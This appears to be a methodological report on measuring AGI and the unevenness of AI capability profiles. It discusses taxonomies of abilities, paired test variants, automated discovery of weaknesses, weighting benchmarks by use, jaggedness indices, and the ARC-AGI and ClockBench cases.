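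*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive skills. It divides these skills into ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of factor analysis of test scores.

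| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability breaks down into narrower skills that are scored separately. Long-term memory retrieval, for example, has 6 points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and 4 for not making up facts. Both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the points for not making up facts.

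A model's score on each ability is much more useful than its total score. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from one conversation to the next. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 10 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. A developer can fix that kind of gap by adding a new type of input, but that wouldn't help a model that already takes in sound and still can't repeat a rhythm.

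In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points for the two together, and he doubts we could call a system generally intelligent if it retained nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can offset the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the point. They describe a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage as having a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting the profile along with the total.

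The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues consists of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of items. Evaluators can therefore use the best tests available at the time, but two graders may score the same model differently. The researchers' website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the results don't show the profiles of current models.

A builder also has to decide whether a model may use tools to make up for a missing ability. Developers can partly compensate for poor long-term memory by putting a whole project's files into the prompt, and for unreliable recall by giving the model a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they mask the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from its tools. Running the memory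 items with and without the workaround would show whether users are likely to notice the gap today, and how badly the system might do on a project too long for the prompt.

Burnell and colleagues' list also has ten entries but divides the mind differently. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these faculties. Unlike Hendrycks's list, this one treats metacognition as a separate entry but not mathematics. Burnell and colleagues found few good benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a hackathon on the competition website Kaggle to help fill such gaps.

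*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) arranges 14 domains and 91 narrower skills in three layers. Perception, attention and memory are at the bottom, language and reasoning are in the middle, and planning and moral reasoning are at the top. Evaluators can use the layers to choose follow-up tests when a model fails. Judging whether someone acted wrongly often requires working out what they intended, so a model that fails moral questions should also take simpler tests about people's intentions. The links between layers come from research on people, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated these links.

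They also used the list to find out what researchers study. Language models labelled 15,934 papers from four major conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these papers, 22.3% directly studied the meaning of language and 21.3% directly studied reasoning, but less than 2% did so for each of emotion, theory of mind, social interaction, creativity, culture and morality. Coverage within a domain could be narrow too. Of the papers on attention, 99.3% dealt with picking out relevant information and only 21.9% with staying focused on it. Weaknesses in neglected domains are more likely to have gone unnoticed, though models aren't necessarily weak there.

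One test per ability isn't enough, whichever list of abilities a builder uses. Burnell and colleagues recommend several tasks with different formats, because quirks of a format can raise or lower scores for both people and models. Suppose a model does well on a multiple-choice memory test and badly on an open-ended one. A builder who used only one of these tests would report memory as a strength or a weakness depending on which test they chose.

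### Building paired variants

Two task families usually differ in many ways, so a gap between them could have many causes. Paired variants narrow these down by changing only one feature. The approach owes much to two projects from 2020. CheckList, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, borrowed ideas from software testing. One of its tests changes a name in a sentence and checks that a program's output stays the same. Matt Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets use small edits that usually change the right answer, such as turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one.

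A suite needs both edits that change the correct answer and edits that leave it the same. A model that overlooks the altered detail will do well when the answer stays the same and badly when it changes. A model that overreacts to small changes will make mistakes on edits that don't affect the answer.

Suppose a builder writes 200 pairs. The model solves both versions of 124 pairs, only the original of 36, only the variant of 6 and neither version of 34. It scores 80% on the originals and 65% on the variants, a gap of 15 points. Only the 42 pairs with different results contribute to the gap. If b is the number of pairs solved only in the original form, c the number solved only as variants and n the total number of pairs, then

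gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error is the typical size of chance error. Here it is √(42 − 4.5) / 200, or about 3 points, so the 95% interval for the true gap is about 9 to 21 points. If the edit made no difference, each of the 42 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 would happen about three times in a million.

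Pairing makes the estimate more precise because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other. With 200 originals and 200 unrelated variants, the same scores would give a standard error of 4.4 points, and the builder would need about 413 questions of each kind to match the precision of the 200 pairs. With only 50 pairs in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 6 points and the interval would run from 3 to 27 points.

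Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some pairs would split even if both versions were identical. Running the originals twice shows how many splits to expect from this alone. These splits should go about equally in both directions, so they make the measured gap less certain but don't make it larger or smaller on average.

Even a precisely measured gap may only mean that the variants are harder, as with some of the altered mathematics problems described earlier. A builder can check this by giving both versions to people. If people score 95% on the originals and 90% on the variants, greater difficulty could explain roughly 5 points of the model's 15-point gap. Variants also help against contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrased questions, or similar but distinct ones, because some companies train their models on data very close to the tests.

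### Difficulty, human baselines and private items

A gap can't show up if every item is too easy or too hard. A model might score 99% on both simple arithmetic and simple clock questions, but 90% on harder arithmetic and 30% on harder clock questions. Each family therefore needs items at several levels of difficulty, ideally rated by how much of each ability they demand.

Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models. François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks deliberately include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A suite of only expert questions can show where a model falls short of experts, but not where it fails at tasks any adult can do. Burnell and colleagues recommend including both these easy tasks and tasks that test the limits of human ability.

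If builders keep only the items that models fail, they will always find a large gap, so its size doesn't show how common such failures are. They would get a fairer estimate by choosing a kind of task first and then keeping all the sound items, including those that models solve.

Comparing a model with people also requires giving both the same test. Burnell and colleagues specify the same items, instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. For the human baseline, they propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They say that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including Hendrycks's, lack robust comparisons with human performance. In Hendrycks's definition, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability it lists, so a typical well-educated adult might score less.

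The items should preferably be private, because a model that has seen the solutions may succeed without having the ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, for example, reports scores from a semi-private set of games, while the replays anyone can watch come from public games. Secrecy is hard to maintain, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its developer's servers. Secrecy also stops outsiders from spotting faulty items, which is a good reason to have an independent party audit both the tasks and the results, as Burnell and colleagues advise.

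### Searching for unexpected weaknesses

A builder can plan tests only for weaknesses that someone has thought of. To find others, researchers have automated the search, either by regrouping the items in an existing benchmark or by having a model write new items.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, regroup existing items in four steps:

1. A language model describes the ability that each item calls for, without mentioning the item's content.
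2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the items into groups with similar descriptions, then divides each group again until it reaches single items. The result is a tree.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups within it.

EvalTree then searches down the tree for groups where the model's accuracy is significantly below a user-set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model solves 15 of the 40 items in a group, or 37.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time, so the group counts as weak. Solving 3 of 8 items gives the same accuracy, but a model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly 17% of the time. EvalTree reports a weak group only if all of its sufficiently large subgroups are weak too. Otherwise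 it searches further down, so that it can report a weakness in abstract algebra, for instance, instead of in algebra as a whole.

On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. To check their method, Zeng and colleagues used one part of a benchmark to find groups of items the models did badly on, then tested the models on items of the same kinds from another part. The models did badly on the new items too, including mathematics problems from a different benchmark. Extra training aimed at a small Llama model's weaknesses raised its MATH score 2.5 times as much as training aimed at mathematics in general.

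Some apparent weaknesses in a model are caused by flaws in the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of prompts about sensitive communication. The group contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

EvalTree can't find a weakness that the benchmark's items don't test. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) has a model write new items instead. Given a field such as history, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes about 50 questions on each, taking the answers from Wikipedia. The model under test answers without seeing the articles. GPT-4 then uses the model's accuracy on each topic to propose five more that might be harder. To avoid trivia, the program drops topics whose Wikipedia articles have fewer than 500,000 views.

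After eight rounds, the program ranks the topics by how hard they are for the best model, how far apart the models' scores are, and how badly older benchmarks predict the models' order. It then writes a new, larger set of questions on the top-ranked topic. In economics, it chose Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6th on existing economics tests but came 16th on Fordism, while the much smaller OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. Gemini Pro also fell seven places on questions about the Permian extinction.

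These models are old, but the method is still a useful example. Reviewers found errors in about 5% of the questions, and in 7.2% of those on science. One sample question asks what happened to ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid, during the Permian extinction. Its official answer describes a die-off 10 million years before the main event, so a model could be marked wrong for answering the question as written.

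*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a way to search for gaps across fields. One model, the "scientist", writes tests for another, the "subject", which may be a copy of itself. The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, it reads a random sample from the archive, proposes a new family of tasks and writes the code to run and score them. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards any proposal that isn't interestingly new. The subject attempts each surviving task several times. The program records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness, and adds the task to the archive.

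With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. When it had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't replace "dog". About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end, so 5,000 rounds hadn't exhausted the possible tasks.

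Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Automatic scoring mostly agreed with human scoring, but it was slightly too lenient and less reliable on the hardest tasks. In one reported success, GPT-4o identified a solid from descriptions of its front, side and top. If the front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high above it, the solid is 7 units tall, but the side view gives a height of 5. GPT-4o gave the height as 5 without mentioning the conflict, so it's doubtful that its answer shows the spatial reasoning Lu and colleagues credit it with.

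Writing test items has become cheap. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes agents that build software-engineering benchmarks from a written specification, at an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 per item. The agents run each item to confirm that it works, but Bouzenia and Pradel caution that someone still has to check whether it is valid in other respects.

### Retesting the worst results

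Testing many families will turn up some gaps that aren't real. If a statistical test wrongly flags 5% of families that have no gap, a suite with 100 such families will produce about five false gaps, and the chance of at least one is more than 99%. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when they set the threshold.

The lowest score in a large search usually understates the model's true accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on all 100 families and each family has 50 items. By chance alone, the lowest of the 100 scores will typically be about 54%. A builder who published that score would be reporting a 16-point weakness that doesn't exist. If the builder retested the same family on 50 new items, the model's expected score would be 70%.

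Retesting with fresh items removes most false gaps but also some real ones. Suppose the suite also has 10 families where the model is truly weak, and the test detects 80% of real weaknesses each time. The first round would flag about 13 families, five of them wrongly. A second round would keep six or seven of the real gaps and an average of 0.25 false ones. The builder could instead run a single, much stricter test, such as one that flags only 0.05% of sound families, but it would miss more real gaps unless each family had more items.

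The second round has to use new items. Running the same ones again only averages out the model's inconsistency, and if the original 50 happened to be unusually hard, they still will be. New items from the same source can also have the same faults. AutoBencher writes a fresh set for its winning topic, but it uses the same model that wrote the first set, so a person should read some of the failures before treating them as evidence of a weakness.

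### Weighting the families by use

An average over a suite also depends on how much each family counts. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a system makes more errors in use than on a benchmark when an organisation relies most on the kinds of task that the system handles worst. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of letters and 40% of contracts:

| | Share of letters | Share of contracts | Average error rate |
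|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Law firm | 40% | 60% | 24.8% |

The average error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8% on the benchmark and 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40% = 24.8% at the firm. The firm would see more than four times as many errors as the benchmark suggests, although the model is the same and the 2% and 40% error rates are both accurate. A company that wrote almost nothing but letters would see fewer errors than the benchmark suggests.

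The weights can also change which model is better. A rival with error rates of 8% on letters and 12% on contracts would average 8.4% on the benchmark, worse than the first model. At the law firm it would average 10.4%, less than half of the first model's average. The benchmark can also understate improvements. Halving the first model's error rate on contracts would lower its average by only 2 points on the benchmark but by 12 points at the firm.

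Gans concludes that providers should report results by task category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. An organisation can also use those results to decide which work to give the model. In Gans's bridge example, someone who can't tell the short, safe spans from the long, risky ones may have to avoid the whole bridge, but they could still cross the short ones if they had a map. Likewise, the law firm could let the model write letters and leave the contracts to its lawyers.

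New weights can't correct for differences within a category, such as when a firm's contracts are longer than the benchmark's. They can also make the average depend more on categories with few items. A benchmark of 200 items with the proportions in the table has only 20 contracts, so the standard error of the 40% error rate is about 11 points. At the firm's weights, that alone contributes 6.6 points of uncertainty to the firm's average. With 200 contracts, the contribution would be about 2 points.

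## How to measure a profile and tell whether it is becoming more even

Part of the unevenness in any measured profile is chance. If a model solves a share p₁ of the n₁ items in one task family and p₂ of the n₂ items in another, the standard error of the difference between its scores is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

For a model that would solve 70% of the items in either family in the long run, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 9 points with 50 items per family and about 3 points with 400. With 50 items per family, the scores will differ by more than 9 points about a third of the time, even though the model is equally good at both.

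Finding out whether a profile is becoming more even takes more items than measuring a single gap, because comparing an old model's gap with a new model's involves four scores. The standard error of the change is about 13 points with 50 items per family and 4.6 with 400. If a gap had shrunk from 20 points to 10, a tester would probably miss the change with 50 items per family and would detect it only a little more than half the time with 400. Giving both models the same items reduces the error, as it did with paired variants.

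A finer profile leaves fewer items for each skill. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, sorted 903 hard problems from the MATH benchmark into 28 groups by skill, or about 32 problems per group. A score from 32 problems has a standard error of about 8 points. Liu and colleagues therefore used the answers of 2,765 models together and estimated only whether each model had mastered each skill. Their formula gives each problem two probabilities of being solved: a higher one, say 90%, for models that have mastered every skill it needs, and a lower one, say 10%, for models that lack at least one. Answers from the other models help to estimate these probabilities. The resulting profile shows which skills a model seems to lack, but not how large each gap is, because a half-learned skill has to count as either mastered or not.

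### Rating what each item demands

A model can score lower on one family of items than on another because the items are harder, even if it is equally able in both. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) deals with this by rating how much of each ability an item demands. The ADeLe Team, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, defined 18 scales for abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Experts helped write a rubric for each scale, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate the items.

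The researchers then plot a model's success rate against the demand level. One simple measure of ability is the level at which success falls to 50%. Suppose a model solves 95% of items with a reasoning demand of 1, 85% at level 2, 65% at level 3 and 35% at level 4. Its success rate falls to 50% halfway between levels 3 and 4, so its reasoning ability is 3.5. The model would score well on a benchmark made up mostly of level 2 items and badly on one made up mostly of level 4 items, but its estimated ability should be about the same on both.

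The team tested whether such profiles predict which items a model will solve. Their score is how often the method gave an item the model solved a higher chance of success than one it failed. Guessing would score 50%. Across 15 models, the method scored 78 to 88% on new items from familiar tasks and 73 to 85% on tasks it had not seen. The small drop is encouraging because a profile is meant to predict performance on untested work. The models are old, though, with OpenAI's o1 among the most capable.

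The ratings also cast doubt on comparisons between benchmarks. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with those their items require. The overlap was at most 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. A gap between scores on a "reasoning" benchmark and a "data analysis" benchmark may therefore not be a gap between those two abilities.

The ADeLe Team prefers scales defined in advance to factor analysis, which finds abilities in the differences between models and so misses any ability that every model has or every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for instance, both scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks's definition of AGI, so an analysis of those two models could not reveal it as a separate ability. This is a good reason to test against fixed standards. But models can differ from each other in only one to three capabilities and still be jagged, although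 the team calls it inconsistent to believe both. In the invented exam and clock scores at the start of this report, one number accounts for every difference between the models, but all of them are uneven compared with people.

Items that demand much of one ability usually demand much of others, which is a harder problem for demand scales. If a model fails an item that needs both reasoning and obscure knowledge, a lack of either could be the cause. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied the method to 19,535 items from 22 datasets. They began with 18 abilities of their own and dropped two because the two models rating the items gave inconsistent ratings for them. The demands for many of the other 16 were so closely correlated that the researchers merged them into eight.

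### Four abilities instead of one

Another way to get a profile is to extend the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index can't include people easily. Most people do very well on visual puzzles and little better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions, and many models do the reverse, so no single number can put people and models in the right order on both. A version from September 2026 gives each model, and each of nine human groups, four abilities:

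score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Each θ is one of the test-taker's four abilities, and each a is a loading, which sets how much that ability counts on the benchmark. d is the benchmark's difficulty, and c is the score from guessing. Suppose a four-option science exam has c = 0.25 and d = 1, with a loading of 1 on science, 0.5 on puzzles and almost nothing on the other two abilities. A model with a science ability of 2 and a puzzle ability of 0 should score 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(1), or about 80%. A person with a science ability of 0 and a puzzle ability of 2 should score 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(0), or about 63%.

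Because the formula adds the abilities up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This assumption fits some exams better than it fits reading a clock, where scientific knowledge doesn't help if you can't see the hands. The builders also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fitting program did not converge on a solution.

The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single-ability version. However, only 6% of the score matrix was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of abilities.

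To make the runs agree, the builders added two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. Each new model in a family was also likely to be better than the one before, unless the data indicated otherwise. All ten runs then found the same four abilities, but they still disagreed about where people stood:

| Best models compared with people | Six runs | Four runs |
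|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Above average people, below experts | Below average people |
| Long agentic tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing every human group |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group | Above every human group |

Both solutions fit the scores equally well. In the four minority runs, the best models are further ahead of people at agentic work and further behind at puzzles, so their profile is more uneven. More human scores on agentic tasks would help settle which solution is right, because the human positions there depend on only a few measurements.

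The assumption that new models improve also limits what the index can show about weak spots. No leading model has scores on the older question-answering tests that best define the fourth ability, so these models' positions on it come from the assumption, not from results. The builders therefore left that ability out of their forecasts. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, wherever a recent model has few scores.

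### One number for unevenness

The jaggedness index from Morris and colleagues condenses a profile into a single number. For each task, they first express the model's score x in terms of human scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and clip the result at a limit C:

z = (x − μ) / σ, but no higher than C and no lower than −C

They suggest C = 3. The index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over N tasks:

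J = √(Σ(z − z̄)² / N)

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of 0. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models on the 2025 AIME and ARC-AGI-1. The last row of this table adds a model with perfect scores.

| | AIME (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 | AIME, z | ARC-AGI-1, z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 6.24 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 | – |
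| People, standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15 | 100% | +2.50 | +1.57 | 0.47 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. J fell because the newer model gained much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 AIME points, so its successor could gain little on that test. If the mathematics test had been harder, J might have fallen less or not at all.

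A model with perfect scores on both tests still has an index of 0.47, because a perfect AIME score is more standard deviations above the human average than a perfect puzzle score is. A model with a perfect puzzle score would have to get about three AIME questions wrong to reach an index of zero.

The two human groups also differ in expertise. The AIME scores come from contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle scores come from a more ordinary group. Suppose ordinary adults averaged 1 on the AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both Gemini models would then be more than eight standard deviations above the human average in mathematics, and clipping would reduce those scores to 3. Their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26 instead of 1.50 and 0.91.

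Clipping keeps one very large strength from dominating the index, but it can also hide unevenness above the human range. A model that is 4 standard deviations above people at coding and 9 above at recalling facts gets a 3 for both, so its index is 0 instead of the 2.5 it would be without clipping. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile.

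Sampling error pushes the index up because random errors spread the scores out. Suppose a model's true accuracy equals the human average of 70% in each of ten families, each family has 50 items, and human scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The model's true index is 0, but chance alone would typically produce about 0.4. With 400 items per family, it would produce about 0.14. A developer that tested its new model on more items than its old one could therefore report a smoother profile even if the true profile had not changed.

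Morris and colleagues use the Gemini figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a profile. With more tasks, the index would be more useful for comparing models tested on the same items, as long as the human scores came from one group and the profile appeared beside the index.

### Capability has no natural unit

To measure unevenness, we need to know how large an improvement in mathematics is equal to a given improvement in reading clocks. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that we have no way to do this. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but isn't 50% better. Test scores can rank people or models without showing how far apart they are.

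The same objection applies to more elaborate scales. In Epoch's formula, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 is a gain of one unit, and going from 27% to 88% is a gain of three. Those distances depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose, and other curves can also fit the scores. Similarly, the essay considers two charts of progress essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, even though Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line and METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards.

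The choice of scale can decide whether a gap is growing or shrinking. Suppose a new model raises an exam score from 90% to 99% and a clock-reading score from 50% to 80%. In percentage points, the gap between the two falls from 40 to 19. On the scale that BenchPress uses, log(s / (100 − s)), where s is the percentage score, the gap grows from 2.2 to 3.2. This is mainly because the new model makes a tenth as many mistakes as before on the exam, but two fifths as many on clock reading.

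Dividing by the human standard deviation, as the jaggedness index does, doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that one standard deviation among people counts the same in every ability. That assumption is a convention rather than a fact about the abilities, though it is a fairly natural one for asking how unusual a model would be as a person.

The objection doesn't apply to every claim. If a model's score at reading clocks rises and the human score stays the same, the model has moved closer to people at that task on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. Costs can also provide a unit. An employer who loses $50 for each mistake, whatever the task, has good reason to compare error rates in percentage points, and can tell whether the model's weak tasks are becoming less expensive relative to its strong ones.

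### Similar shapes at different levels

In their August 2026 report, Prunty and colleagues compared six models from Google and OpenAI and found that levels varied much more across the eight abilities than across the models. Every model was strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects and how to use them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall level at 3.70, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.38, and the other four were between about 2.6 and 2.9.

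To separate the abilities, the researchers subtracted an item's demand on each ability from the model's level of that ability, and let the smallest margin count most towards the chance of success. They then looked for the levels that best explained which items each model had solved. In a trial with 20 simulated models, the method recovered the shapes of the profiles with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulated models followed the same formula the method assumes, so the trial doesn't show that real models follow it.

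These are the averages for five of the eight abilities:

| Ability | Accuracy on items that require it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Language and instrumental reasoning differ by 2 points in accuracy and by 2.8 steps on the demand scale in estimated level. Most items require both abilities, so their accuracies were bound to be similar. The large difference in level comes from how the method attributes failures to each ability. The three lowest abilities were also the hardest for the method to separate from the others, so how far they fall below the rest is less certain than the table suggests.

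Errors in the item ratings used for all six models could also produce part of the profile shape they share. If the raters had put every object-permanence item one level too low, all six models would appear about one unit worse at object permanence than they are. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one scale is as demanding as level 4 on another. Comparing two models on the same ability is safer because such an error affects both equally.

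Such comparisons showed one clear exception to the shared shape. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, scored 4.25 in planning and simulation, while the next-best model scored 2.37. Both Gemini 3 models were also well ahead in combining and controlling information, but differed little from the rest in knowledge and language.

Like correlated scores, this pattern is consistent with both a single general ability and similar training across developers. The finding comes from only six models from two companies, none of them among today's best, so it needs to be repeated on newer models and on Claude, whose profile stood out in Epoch AI's analysis.

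### Visual puzzles

ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, is the best-known record of a gap closing. On the first version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23 points below the average person and Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points above. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, ranks Gemini 3 Deep Think first on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as of February 2026. The model scored 84.6%, up from 45.1% for an earlier preview.

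Scores in such lists are not always comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is listed at 52.9% with its highest reasoning setting and at 72.9% with an added refinement procedure. A reader who mistook these for the scores of an older and a newer model would credit the newer one with a 20-point gain that came from the set-up.

For ARC-AGI-3, the comparable scores are ARC Prize's own. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness in September 2026. Astra's 99.9% score is not comparable with these because it used the other harness. Astra's 62.7% is higher than OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average human tester, though the human and model scores may not come from the same games.

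ARC-AGI's designers deliberately look for weaknesses, so a rising score on one version shows that a known gap is closing. Low initial scores on the next version show that the designers could still find another gap, but not how many others remained.

### Reading clocks

Clock reading is a useful second case because models still trail people at it. Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock faces, and people read about nine in ten correctly. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, 61.7% of the clocks were not read correctly by any model. When people were wrong, their median error was 3 minutes, compared with an hour for the best model and about three hours for the weakest models, which is what random guessing would give on a 12-hour dial.

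The best published score has risen quickly since then:

| Date | Best score | Clocks read, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 24 |
| By January 2026 | 39.4% | 71 |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 91 |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 120 |

The first and last figures come from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026), the second from Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, and the third, for GPT-5.4, from Stanford HAI. All four match a whole number of clocks out of 180, which suggests that the size of the test hasn't changed. With 180 clocks, the standard error of a score near 50% is under 4 points, so the 16-point rise after March is unlikely to be due to chance. The human figure is less certain, because it has ranged from 89.1% to 90.7% and the original baseline came from five people.

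The gap between the best model and people therefore shrank from about 76 points to about 23 in a year. But clock reading has not simply followed general capability. On an undated copy of the leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL leads with 39.4%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 28.9%. More reasoning also can't help much if a model has misread the hands. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, but GPT-5 Pro, which does much more reasoning, scored 11.1%. The reasoning version of Qwen 3-VL also did worse than the ordinary one, at 14.4%.

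Targeted training can improve clock reading without making it robust. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at familiar styles of clock, but not at real photographs or at clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. If developers have since trained on clocks like ClockBench's, some of the recent gain may not carry over to other clocks either. Testing the models on a new set of clock photographs would be a good way to check.

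### Closing known gaps and having fewer gaps

We can't tell from a list of famous weaknesses whether gaps are becoming rarer, because people chose the entries for being striking. Developers also have a reason to fix a weakness once it becomes famous, so puzzle and clock scores can rise sharply even if the total number of weaknesses stays the same, or grows because models take on new kinds of work. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of the human score, but that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks.

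*Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test from November 2026 that checks whether models answer simple questions consistently across repeated attempts and small changes in wording. An average score can hide inconsistency. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of five versions of a question, with independent errors, will get all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

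Some of the remaining gaps may be in work that is hard to score. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick said they were in taste and judgement. That would fit the argument that progress is slowest where no machine can check the answer, but it also means the evidence is mostly people's impressions. A tester could get better evidence by having several people compare answers without knowing which came from a model. Disagreements between raters would add to the error, so a test of taste would need more items than a test of arithmetic to be equally precise.

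To find out whether models have fewer gaps than before, a tester would have to choose task families without regard to how models do on them. One way is to draw 200 families at random from records of ordinary work, test people and the best model on each, and count the families where the model does clearly worse than people. A year later, the tester would draw 200 new families by the same rule and count again. Reusing the old families would mix general improvement with fixes developers had aimed at those families.

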